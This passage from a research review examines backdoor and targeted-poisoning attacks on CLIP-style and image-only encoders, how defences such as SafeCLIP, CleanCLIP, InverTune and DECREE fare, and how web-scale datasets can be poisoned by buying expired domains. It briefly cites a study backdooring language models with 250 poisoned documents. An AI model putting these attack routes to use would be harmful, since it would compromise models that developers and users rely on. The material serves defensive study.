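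In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, SafeCLIP reduced most attacks to 0% success, and none succeeded more than 5% of the time. When they doubled the poisoning rate for attacks on chosen photographs to 0.1%, the success rate was 6.25% on the larger of two datasets and 0% on the other. SafeCLIP's average accuracy over ten downstream datasets was slightly higher than ordinary CLIP's, while RoCLIP, with matching every second epoch, lost 9.7 points in zero-shot classification and 8.3 with a linear probe. SafeCLIP increased training time by about 30%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it could not separate most of the poison from clean pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

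SafeCLIP's separate training on images could make it vulnerable to the kind of patch attack that Saha and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding a patch to images with correct captions. After the warm-up, 94.5% of these images were in the risky set, and the attack had a 0% success rate with a linear probe. They attribute the attack's failure to the low poisoning rate and to SafeCLIP matching each image with its nearest neighbour instead of another view of itself.

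Huang and colleagues tested both defences against a wider range of attacks and found more failures. The last column shows their own method, which removes 10% of the data and retrains with the ordinary CLIP loss.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, true captions | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
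| Photo filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Image warping | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Blended image | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% |
| One chosen photograph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Zero-shot accuracy across these tests | 16.2–17.1% | 12.2–15.2% | 16.7–17.6% | 15.8–16.7% |

Filtering the data and then retraining with separate image and text losses added gave the best results in this comparison. It reduced the success rate of every attack in the table to 0.3% or less, with an accuracy of at least 17.4%.

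The difference in results for the chosen photograph may come partly from the number of poisoned copies per image. Huang and colleagues describe choosing one image, which would appear about 230 times at their poisoning rate, while Yang and colleagues attacked 16 images with about 30 to 90 false captions each. The gap on blended images is harder to explain, because SafeCLIP's own paper reports 0.3% success at a slightly higher poisoning rate on the same dataset.

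The accuracy results also conflict. SafeCLIP greatly reduced accuracy in the BadCLIP++ experiments, possibly because those experiments started from OpenAI's well-trained CLIP, whereas SafeCLIP is designed for training from scratch.

For image-only training, a less demanding defence is to crop the second view from near the first. As described earlier, this stopped CorruptEncoder but lowered accuracy by about five points.

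### Repairing an encoder on clean data

A defender who has only a finished encoder can try to remove the backdoor by distillation, which trains a new encoder to imitate the old one on clean images. The new encoder is therefore not trained on the old one's responses to the trigger. Saha and colleagues used distillation against their own patch attack and reduced the average number of false positives from 1,683 to 38, but accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%.

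Distillation was much less effective against BLTO, which kept an 81% success rate. Chen and colleagues showed that BLTO's optimised trigger can fool even a clean encoder, so a student that learned only normal behaviour could still be vulnerable.

CleanCLIP, the defence introduced by Bansal and colleagues, fine-tunes the existing model on clean captioned images with the loss

L = λ₁L_CLIP + λ₂L_within

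L_within is a contrastive loss applied separately to images and captions. It pulls each image toward an altered copy of itself and away from the other images in the batch, and does the same for captions using reworded copies. It never pairs an image with a caption, so it can change how the encoder represents images without reinforcing the link between trigger and caption.

The table shows results for the patch backdoor after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs.

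| Loss used for fine-tuning | Attack success | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 19.06% |
| CLIP loss only | 99.80% | 18.49% |
| Within-modality loss only | 0.90% | 13.05% |
| Both | 10.46% | 18.10% |

The CLIP loss preserves the match between images and text, while the within-modality loss removes most of the backdoor. Raising λ₂ reduced attack success further, with little effect on accuracy.

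CleanCLIP needs enough clean data from a suitable source. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100,000, the patch attack still succeeded 53.0% of the time. With 100,000 pairs from COCO instead of the original data source, the attack succeeded 29.3% of the time, and accuracy fell to 15.0%. On a poisoned version of OpenAI's CLIP, 250,000 clean pairs reduced the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

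The method depends on the data being clean. When Bansal and colleagues trained on poisoned data from the start with the same combined loss, three of four attacks still succeeded 88 to 99% of the time. Yang and colleagues explain that the within-modality loss groups triggered images together, which makes it easier for the CLIP loss to match the whole group with the false captions.

Labelled images are more effective if the user needs only one classifier. Fine-tuning the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs reduced the success rates of four backdoors to at most 0.17%. But this adapts the encoder to one task, and the DRUPE attack partly survived similar retraining.

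### Reconstructing the trigger

BadCLIP largely survives CleanCLIP. InverTune, the defence that Sun and colleagues propose, reconstructs the trigger before removing the backdoor.

InverTune first looks for the target class by creating a single pattern of noise that makes the model misclassify many different images. On a poisoned model, this noise tends to push images toward the attacker's target. InverTune therefore selects the class whose share of predictions rises most when the noise is added:

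target = the class with the largest P_noisy − P_clean

Next, the defence reconstructs a small trigger that moves images toward the target's description while keeping them visually similar to the originals. Finally, it finds the neurons that respond most to this trigger and fine-tunes only those. One loss term makes their activations similar with and without the trigger, and another preserves the model's usual similarities between images and text.

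The table compares InverTune with other repairs on ImageNet. CleanerCLIP and PAR are also fine-tuning defences.

| Defence | Patch success | BadEncoder success | BadCLIP success | Accuracy, BadCLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.73% | 80.13% | 98.36% | 58.32% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.67% | 19.71% | 86.03% | 54.16% |
| CleanCLIP | 4.62% | 5.21% | 75.17% | 54.18% |
| CleanerCLIP | 3.87% | 0.19% | 21.16% | 51.74% |
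| PAR | 6.03% | 2.27% | 17.78% | 50.95% |
| InverTune | 0.02% | 1.02% | 0.49% | 55.25% |

Across all six attacks tested, InverTune cut attack success by an average of 89.88 percentage points and accuracy by about 2.6 points. The paper's abstract gives these averages as 97.87% and 3.07%, but those are the percentage-point changes for BadCLIP alone. The average reduction in attack success is smaller mostly because the other attacks started from lower success rates.

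InverTune requires the model's weights and, in these experiments, 50,000 clean ImageNet images, a tenth of the data given to the other defences. The final fine-tuning uses only 64 images. The clean images come from the same dataset as the accuracy test, which may help preserve accuracy. But InverTune also did well on image-to-text retrieval with COCO, where it reduced BadCLIP's success rate from 99.28% to 0.68%.

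The first step compares how often the model predicts each class, so the defender needs a list of classes that includes the target or something close to it. Sun and colleagues also give a theorem that the noise will reveal the attacker's target, but it assumes that the backdoor has already made the target direction the easiest way to change the model's output. The main evidence that this happens is therefore experimental. The six attacks in the comparison do not include BadCLIP++, which was designed to resist fine-tuning.

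### Detecting a poisoned encoder

DECREE checks an encoder for a backdoor without needing a classifier or labels. It searches for a small patch that gives unrelated images nearly the same embedding. If a very small patch is enough, the encoder probably has a backdoor. The search requires some clean images and access to the encoder's weights.

DRUPE and BadCLIP++ mostly evade DECREE, and published results differ on how reliably DECREE detects BadEncoder. An encoder may therefore contain a backdoor even if DECREE finds none.

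Detection can also get worse on more complex data. When Chen and colleagues tested detectors against Noisy Alignment, the detectors did worse on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, so success on small images is weak evidence of success on larger ones.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy designed their region-level defence for users who can query a model but cannot inspect its weights. Neither DECREE nor InverTune can run in this black-box setting.

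### What each defence needs

The percentages in the last column are attack success rates after the defence, unless marked otherwise.

| Defence | Access needed | Main cost | Attacks tested and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density filter | Training data and control of training | Second training run; about 2 points of accuracy at 1% poison | CTRL on SimCLR: 13.3% with the better setting |
| Channel pruning | Weights; labelled images to choose the cut-off | A narrow range of workable settings | CTRL on SimCLR: 14.3% |
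| Isolation filter, Huang and colleagues | Training data and control of training | Second training run; 10% of the data | Nine attacks on CLIP: at most 15.0%, or 0.3% with extra losses |
| RoCLIP | Control of training | Up to about 10 points of accuracy | Patch: 0.1%; blended image: 51.4%; one chosen photograph: 100% |
| SafeCLIP | Control of training | About 30% more training time | Patch: 0.0%; blended image: 0.3% or 53.6%, depending on the paper |
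| Distillation | Encoder outputs and clean images | 5.5 points of accuracy | Saha and colleagues' patch: 38 false positives; BLTO: 81% |
| CleanCLIP | Weights and about 100,000 clean pairs | About 1 point of accuracy for the patch | Patch: 10.5%; BadCLIP: 75.2% or 89.6%, depending on the paper |
| InverTune | Weights, 50,000 clean images and a list of classes | About 2.6 points of accuracy | Six attacks, including BadEncoder and BadCLIP: at most 1.02% on ImageNet |
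| DECREE | Weights and clean images | Detects a backdoor but does not remove it | BadEncoder: detected in 20% or 100% of encoders; DRUPE and BadCLIP++: mostly missed |

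## How exposed are large foundation models?

Most of the attacks described so far were tested on no more than 15 million training examples. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, and the largest public lists of captioned images have more than 2 billion entries. A larger dataset gives no protection against an attack that needs a fixed number of false pairs, but if the attack needs a fixed share of the data, the attacker must add more false pairs as the dataset grows.

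### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Carlini and Terzis tested how dataset size affects a backdoor attack by shrinking their dataset, because training on a larger one would have cost too much. With 300 triggered images, the attack worked about equally well in 50,000 image-caption pairs and in 3 million. With 75, it stayed effective up to 1 million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million. They suggest that above some threshold number of poisoned examples, adding clean data doesn't weaken the attack.

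The same figures are also consistent with the attack needing a fixed share of the training data. Seventy-five images make up 0.0075% of a million pairs and about 0.004% of 2 million, so the attack began to weaken somewhere between those shares. The 300 images always made up at least 0.01%, so their share never fell that low. If the attack does need a fixed share, the 300 images would have started to weaken at between 4 and 8 million pairs, just past the largest dataset in the test. CLIP's dataset is more than 130 times as large as the largest one tested.

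The breaking point also moves with the set-up, since 75 images in the same 3 million pairs were enough for Bansal and colleagues.

Evidence from language models suggests that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, so the poisoned share of the data fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the attack remained as successful. However, these models learn to predict text rather than match pairs, and the backdoor only had to disrupt their output, which is a less exact task than moving an image into one chosen class out of a thousand.

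Larger models appear to be easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor a model with 1 million parameters. At 5 million, the result varied from run to run, with z-scores from 0.3 to 5.4, and at 30 million, every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. The larger versions of CLIP have hundreds of millions of parameters, so they probably have the capacity to learn a trigger.

Models also differ in architecture. Huang and colleagues ran the same attacks on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and neither was consistently safer. A photo-filter trigger succeeded 78.7% of the time on the ResNet and 41.4% on the transformer, while a blended-image trigger succeeded 75.9% of the time on the ResNet and 95.8% on the transformer.

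### One run on 400 million pairs

The largest published test of poisoning against a contrastive model appears to be a single training run by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million image-caption pairs, for 32 epochs with a batch size of 3,072. The attack was targeted poisoning, with no trigger. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they took 1,000 captions that named the class and replaced their images with one unrelated photograph. The trained model gave six of the ten photographs the attacker's label.

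| Training pairs | False pairs per photograph | Share of the data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million (Carlini and Terzis) | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| 15 million (Carlini and Terzis) | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| 400 million (Carlini and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |

Using 15 false pairs worked less well than using 3, so the number of false pairs isn't all that matters. Dataset size may explain the difference, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. The third row doesn't resolve this, because nobody tried fewer than 1,000 false pairs at that scale. It does show that an attack can succeed on a dataset of 400 million pairs if the attacker can alter 0.00025% of them per target.

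The same run tested a second goal, making a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe. The filter flags a picture if its CLIP embedding is close enough to that of any concept on a list of unsafe ones. The attack worked for nine of ten pictures. This may be the easier goal, since the picture only has to come near one concept on the list, whereas a false label has to match the picture better than 999 others.

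No one has run a comparable test of trigger backdoors. Huang and colleagues repeated eight attacks on Conceptual 12M, a dataset of 12 million pairs, using about 400 GPU-hours per attack, and found that their detectors worked about as well as on the smaller dataset. Newer experiments have often been smaller than this. Yao and colleagues, for example, trained on 1 million pairs in batches of 512. Targeted poisoning reached 50% success by the second epoch in their runs, so this kind of attack may not need the many passes over the data that small experiments use.

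### Changing the pictures behind a published list

Most large image datasets are lists of links and captions, so the images can change after the list is published. Carlini and colleagues studied one way this can happen. When a web domain's registration lapses, someone else can buy the domain and control what the old links return, while the captions stay the same.

They estimated what share of each dataset an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled. The last column below is that share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

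| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |

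For $60, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000. This attacker could have matched the poisoning rate of the small experiments even at full scale, so the dispute over whether the number or the share of poisoned images matters is less important here. Older datasets tend to be easier to alter because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are exposed too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

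Captions are the harder constraint, because an attacker who can change only images needs URLs whose captions already name the target class. In the LAION-400M experiment, Carlini and colleagues chose only classes with at least 1,000 such captions on cheap domains. Many classes would not have qualified.

The attack also affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domain. To measure how often that would happen, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. They counted at least 10 full downloads a month of LAION-400M and at least 29 of Conceptual Captions. OpenAI never published the list of image addresses used to train CLIP, so an attacker could not have used this method to identify which domains to buy.

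After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including both Conceptual Captions sets and LAION-400M, published a cryptographic hash of each picture. A hash is a short string computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes, so users can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. Carlini and colleagues also added this check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

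Checking downloaded images against their original hashes is optional, and it discards many usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded most of the others. A user who requires exact matches keeps only about a third of the dataset, to prevent an attack that may never happen. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

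### What ordinary curation removes

Dataset builders commonly remove duplicates and drop pairs whose image and caption match poorly. Both steps could remove poison, although they aren't meant as defences.

Removing duplicates should hurt targeted poisoning most, because that attack repeats one photograph. In the LAION-400M run, a filter that kept one copy of each picture would have cut each set of 1,000 false pairs to one. Carlini and Terzis doubt that this would stop a determined attacker. They argue that small changes to the copies defeat exact matching without weakening the attack, and that detecting deliberately disguised near-duplicates is an unsolved problem. Backdoors are less vulnerable to duplicate removal because their pictures differ and share only the trigger.

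Ordinary curation also leaves many repeats in a dataset. For example, Huang and colleagues found repeated birthday-cake pictures in the published version of Conceptual Captions.

A caption filter that uses a clean CLIP model should catch the crudest false pairs, such as a cat captioned "banana", because the model would give them low scores. It would be less likely to reject a banana image that contains the trigger and has a true caption, which can also plant a backdoor, or the altered captions of BadCLIP++, which still describe the picture. Filters for badly written text may even help the attacker. Yao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 409 for their poisoned captions and 755 for ordinary web captions, and lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable to a language model.

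The closest thing to a measurement of filtering comes from the RoCLIP paper, where a similarity cut-off would have discarded nearly half of the clean pairs along with most of the poison. But the model that computed the similarity scores was itself being trained on the poison. A separate model trained on clean data should filter better, though the test doesn't measure how much better.

The timing of a filter may matter more than its accuracy. The LAION-400M team used CLIP to filter the image-text pairs before publishing the list, but an attacker who buys a domain on that list can change its images afterwards. The 60% success rate doesn't measure how well the filter works, because Carlini and colleagues swapped the images in a dataset that had already been filtered. Anyone who wants protection from this attack has to filter the pairs again after downloading them.

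### A tampered encoder on a model hub

An attacker who alters a finished encoder and uploads it to a public model hub avoids all of these obstacles. The size of the original dataset hardly matters, because the attacker starts from the trained weights. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes planting backdoors in two released versions of CLIP, including the large ViT-L/14, by fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. Ten epochs on that data amount to 5 million examples, about 1/80 of one pass through CLIP's original training set. The BadCLIP attack used the same total number of pairs and the same number of poisoned ones.

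This route is limited because a victim has to trust and download the attacker's copy instead of the original developer's. Comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published would expose an altered copy, but it can't help if the developer trained on poisoned data or is the attacker.

Users can rarely investigate further, because they have no access to the training data or procedure. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs only the encoder's outputs. Large encoders trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar, so the defence trains a small network to check whether the suspect encoder's embedding of an image is consistent with trusted encoders' embeddings of it. If a trigger makes the suspect encoder place an image of a cat among trucks, the network should detect the mismatch.

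The method depends on the trusted encoders being clean. Two encoders trained on the same poisoned web pages could give the same wrong output, so the method seems better suited to a tampered copy of an encoder than to poison in shared training data.

### Encoders in use in 2026

Chen, Dong and colleagues name CLIP and DINOv2 as public encoders that a defender could use as references. They also study AIMv2 and Qwen2-VL. The list covers test models rather than what companies deploy, but it gives an idea of the range. CLIP learns from images with captions, and DINOv2 learns from images alone. AIMv2 learns by generating instead of matching, so an attack built on false positive pairs does not directly apply to it. Qwen2-VL is a language model with a vision encoder attached.

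CLIP uses the same softmax loss as the models in the poisoning experiments. It differs mainly in its batch size, which is 32,768, compared with 512 to 3,072 in the runs above. By the earlier calculation, poisoned examples appear together more often in large batches, which could weaken a backdoor slightly. The larger batch size would barely affect targeted poisoning, because with 1,000 copies of a given photograph among 400 million pairs, only about one in 12 of CLIP's batches would contain it.

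The evidence for SigLIP, which uses a sigmoid loss, comes from the Noisy Alignment paper, which backdoored a released model by fine-tuning it on 50,000 pairs. This doesn't show how much poisoned data it would take to backdoor a sigmoid-loss model trained from scratch on web data.

The evidence on encoders that learn from images alone comes from datasets no larger than about the size of ImageNet, or 1.3 million images. Saha and colleagues' patch was already much less precise at that scale than on a 100-class subset.

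### Six image-only attacks under one set-up

Dai and colleagues independently tested the image-only attacks. They wanted to use poison as a watermark, so that a dataset's owner could tell whether someone had trained on it. To find candidates, they re-ran six published attacks against SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam, with 1% poison and a ResNet-18. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the four methods. Chance on CIFAR-10 is about 10%.

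| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 13–39% | Near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | About 10% | Not run |
| CorruptEncoder | About 10% | Not run |
| CTRL | 10–98% | Near chance |
| BLTO | 91–93% | About 10 points lower, and unstable |
| Noisy Alignment | 88% to nearly 100% | About 85% to nearly 100% |

Only two of the six attacks worked in every case. An attack's success can depend heavily on the victim's choice of training method. CTRL, for example, succeeded 97.9% of the time against SimCLR but never against MoCo v2.

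Some of the failures reflect the test as much as the attacks. Dai and colleagues attribute the two chance-level results to the presence of the target class, trucks, in the pre-training data, which they say the original designs did not account for. This can't fully explain the result for CorruptEncoder, which reached 96.2% in its own paper on a task with the same 100 classes as the pre-training data. The patch may have failed on ImageNet-100 because it was too small. Dai and colleagues kept its size fixed as the images grew from 32 to 224 pixels across, while Saha and colleagues had used a patch covering about 5% of the image.

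BLTO's success needs a discount too, because its triggers can fool clean encoders. The watermark results contain a sign of this. To detect a watermark, Dai and colleagues measure

Δ = mean similarity of triggered images − mean similarity of the same images without the trigger

which is the top half of Carlini and Terzis's z-score. With BLTO's ImageNet-100 trigger, Δ was 0.11 to 0.24 in poisoned encoders, but it also reached 0.12 in an encoder trained on clean CIFAR-10. For Noisy Alignment, the poisoned encoders scored 0.14 to 0.60 and the clean ones no more than 0.05.

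A watermark requires only this bunching, not the right label, so an attack that works poorly as a backdoor can still be a usable watermark. On CIFAR-10, the patch left a measurable Δ with all four methods, even where it rarely produced the target class. A low attack success rate on a large encoder would therefore not prove that the poison had no effect.

The study does not cover CLIP or any dataset larger than ImageNet-100. It supports the claim that a well-designed attack can work against several training methods, but not that the same attack would work when training on a billion images.

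### Has it happened?

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They had looked for one by searching Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for domains that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in Conceptual Captions, but that domain belonged to a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement.

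The search by Carlini and colleagues could easily have missed an attack. About 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed in some way by August 2022, and the team could inspect only a few thousand domains. Their method also would not detect doctored images posted before the dataset's builders collected them.

The closest known case is the accidental backdoor that Huang and colleagues found when they recovered a working trigger from a publicly released model. It probably came from the birthday-cake pictures, which made up about 0.03% of Conceptual Captions, three times the share that Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor. This is not proven, because Huang and colleagues counted the pictures in Conceptual Captions, while the model was trained on the larger Conceptual 12M. If the pictures were the source, a few hundred repeated pairs passed through ordinary collection and training and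 left a backdoor in a model that anyone could download.
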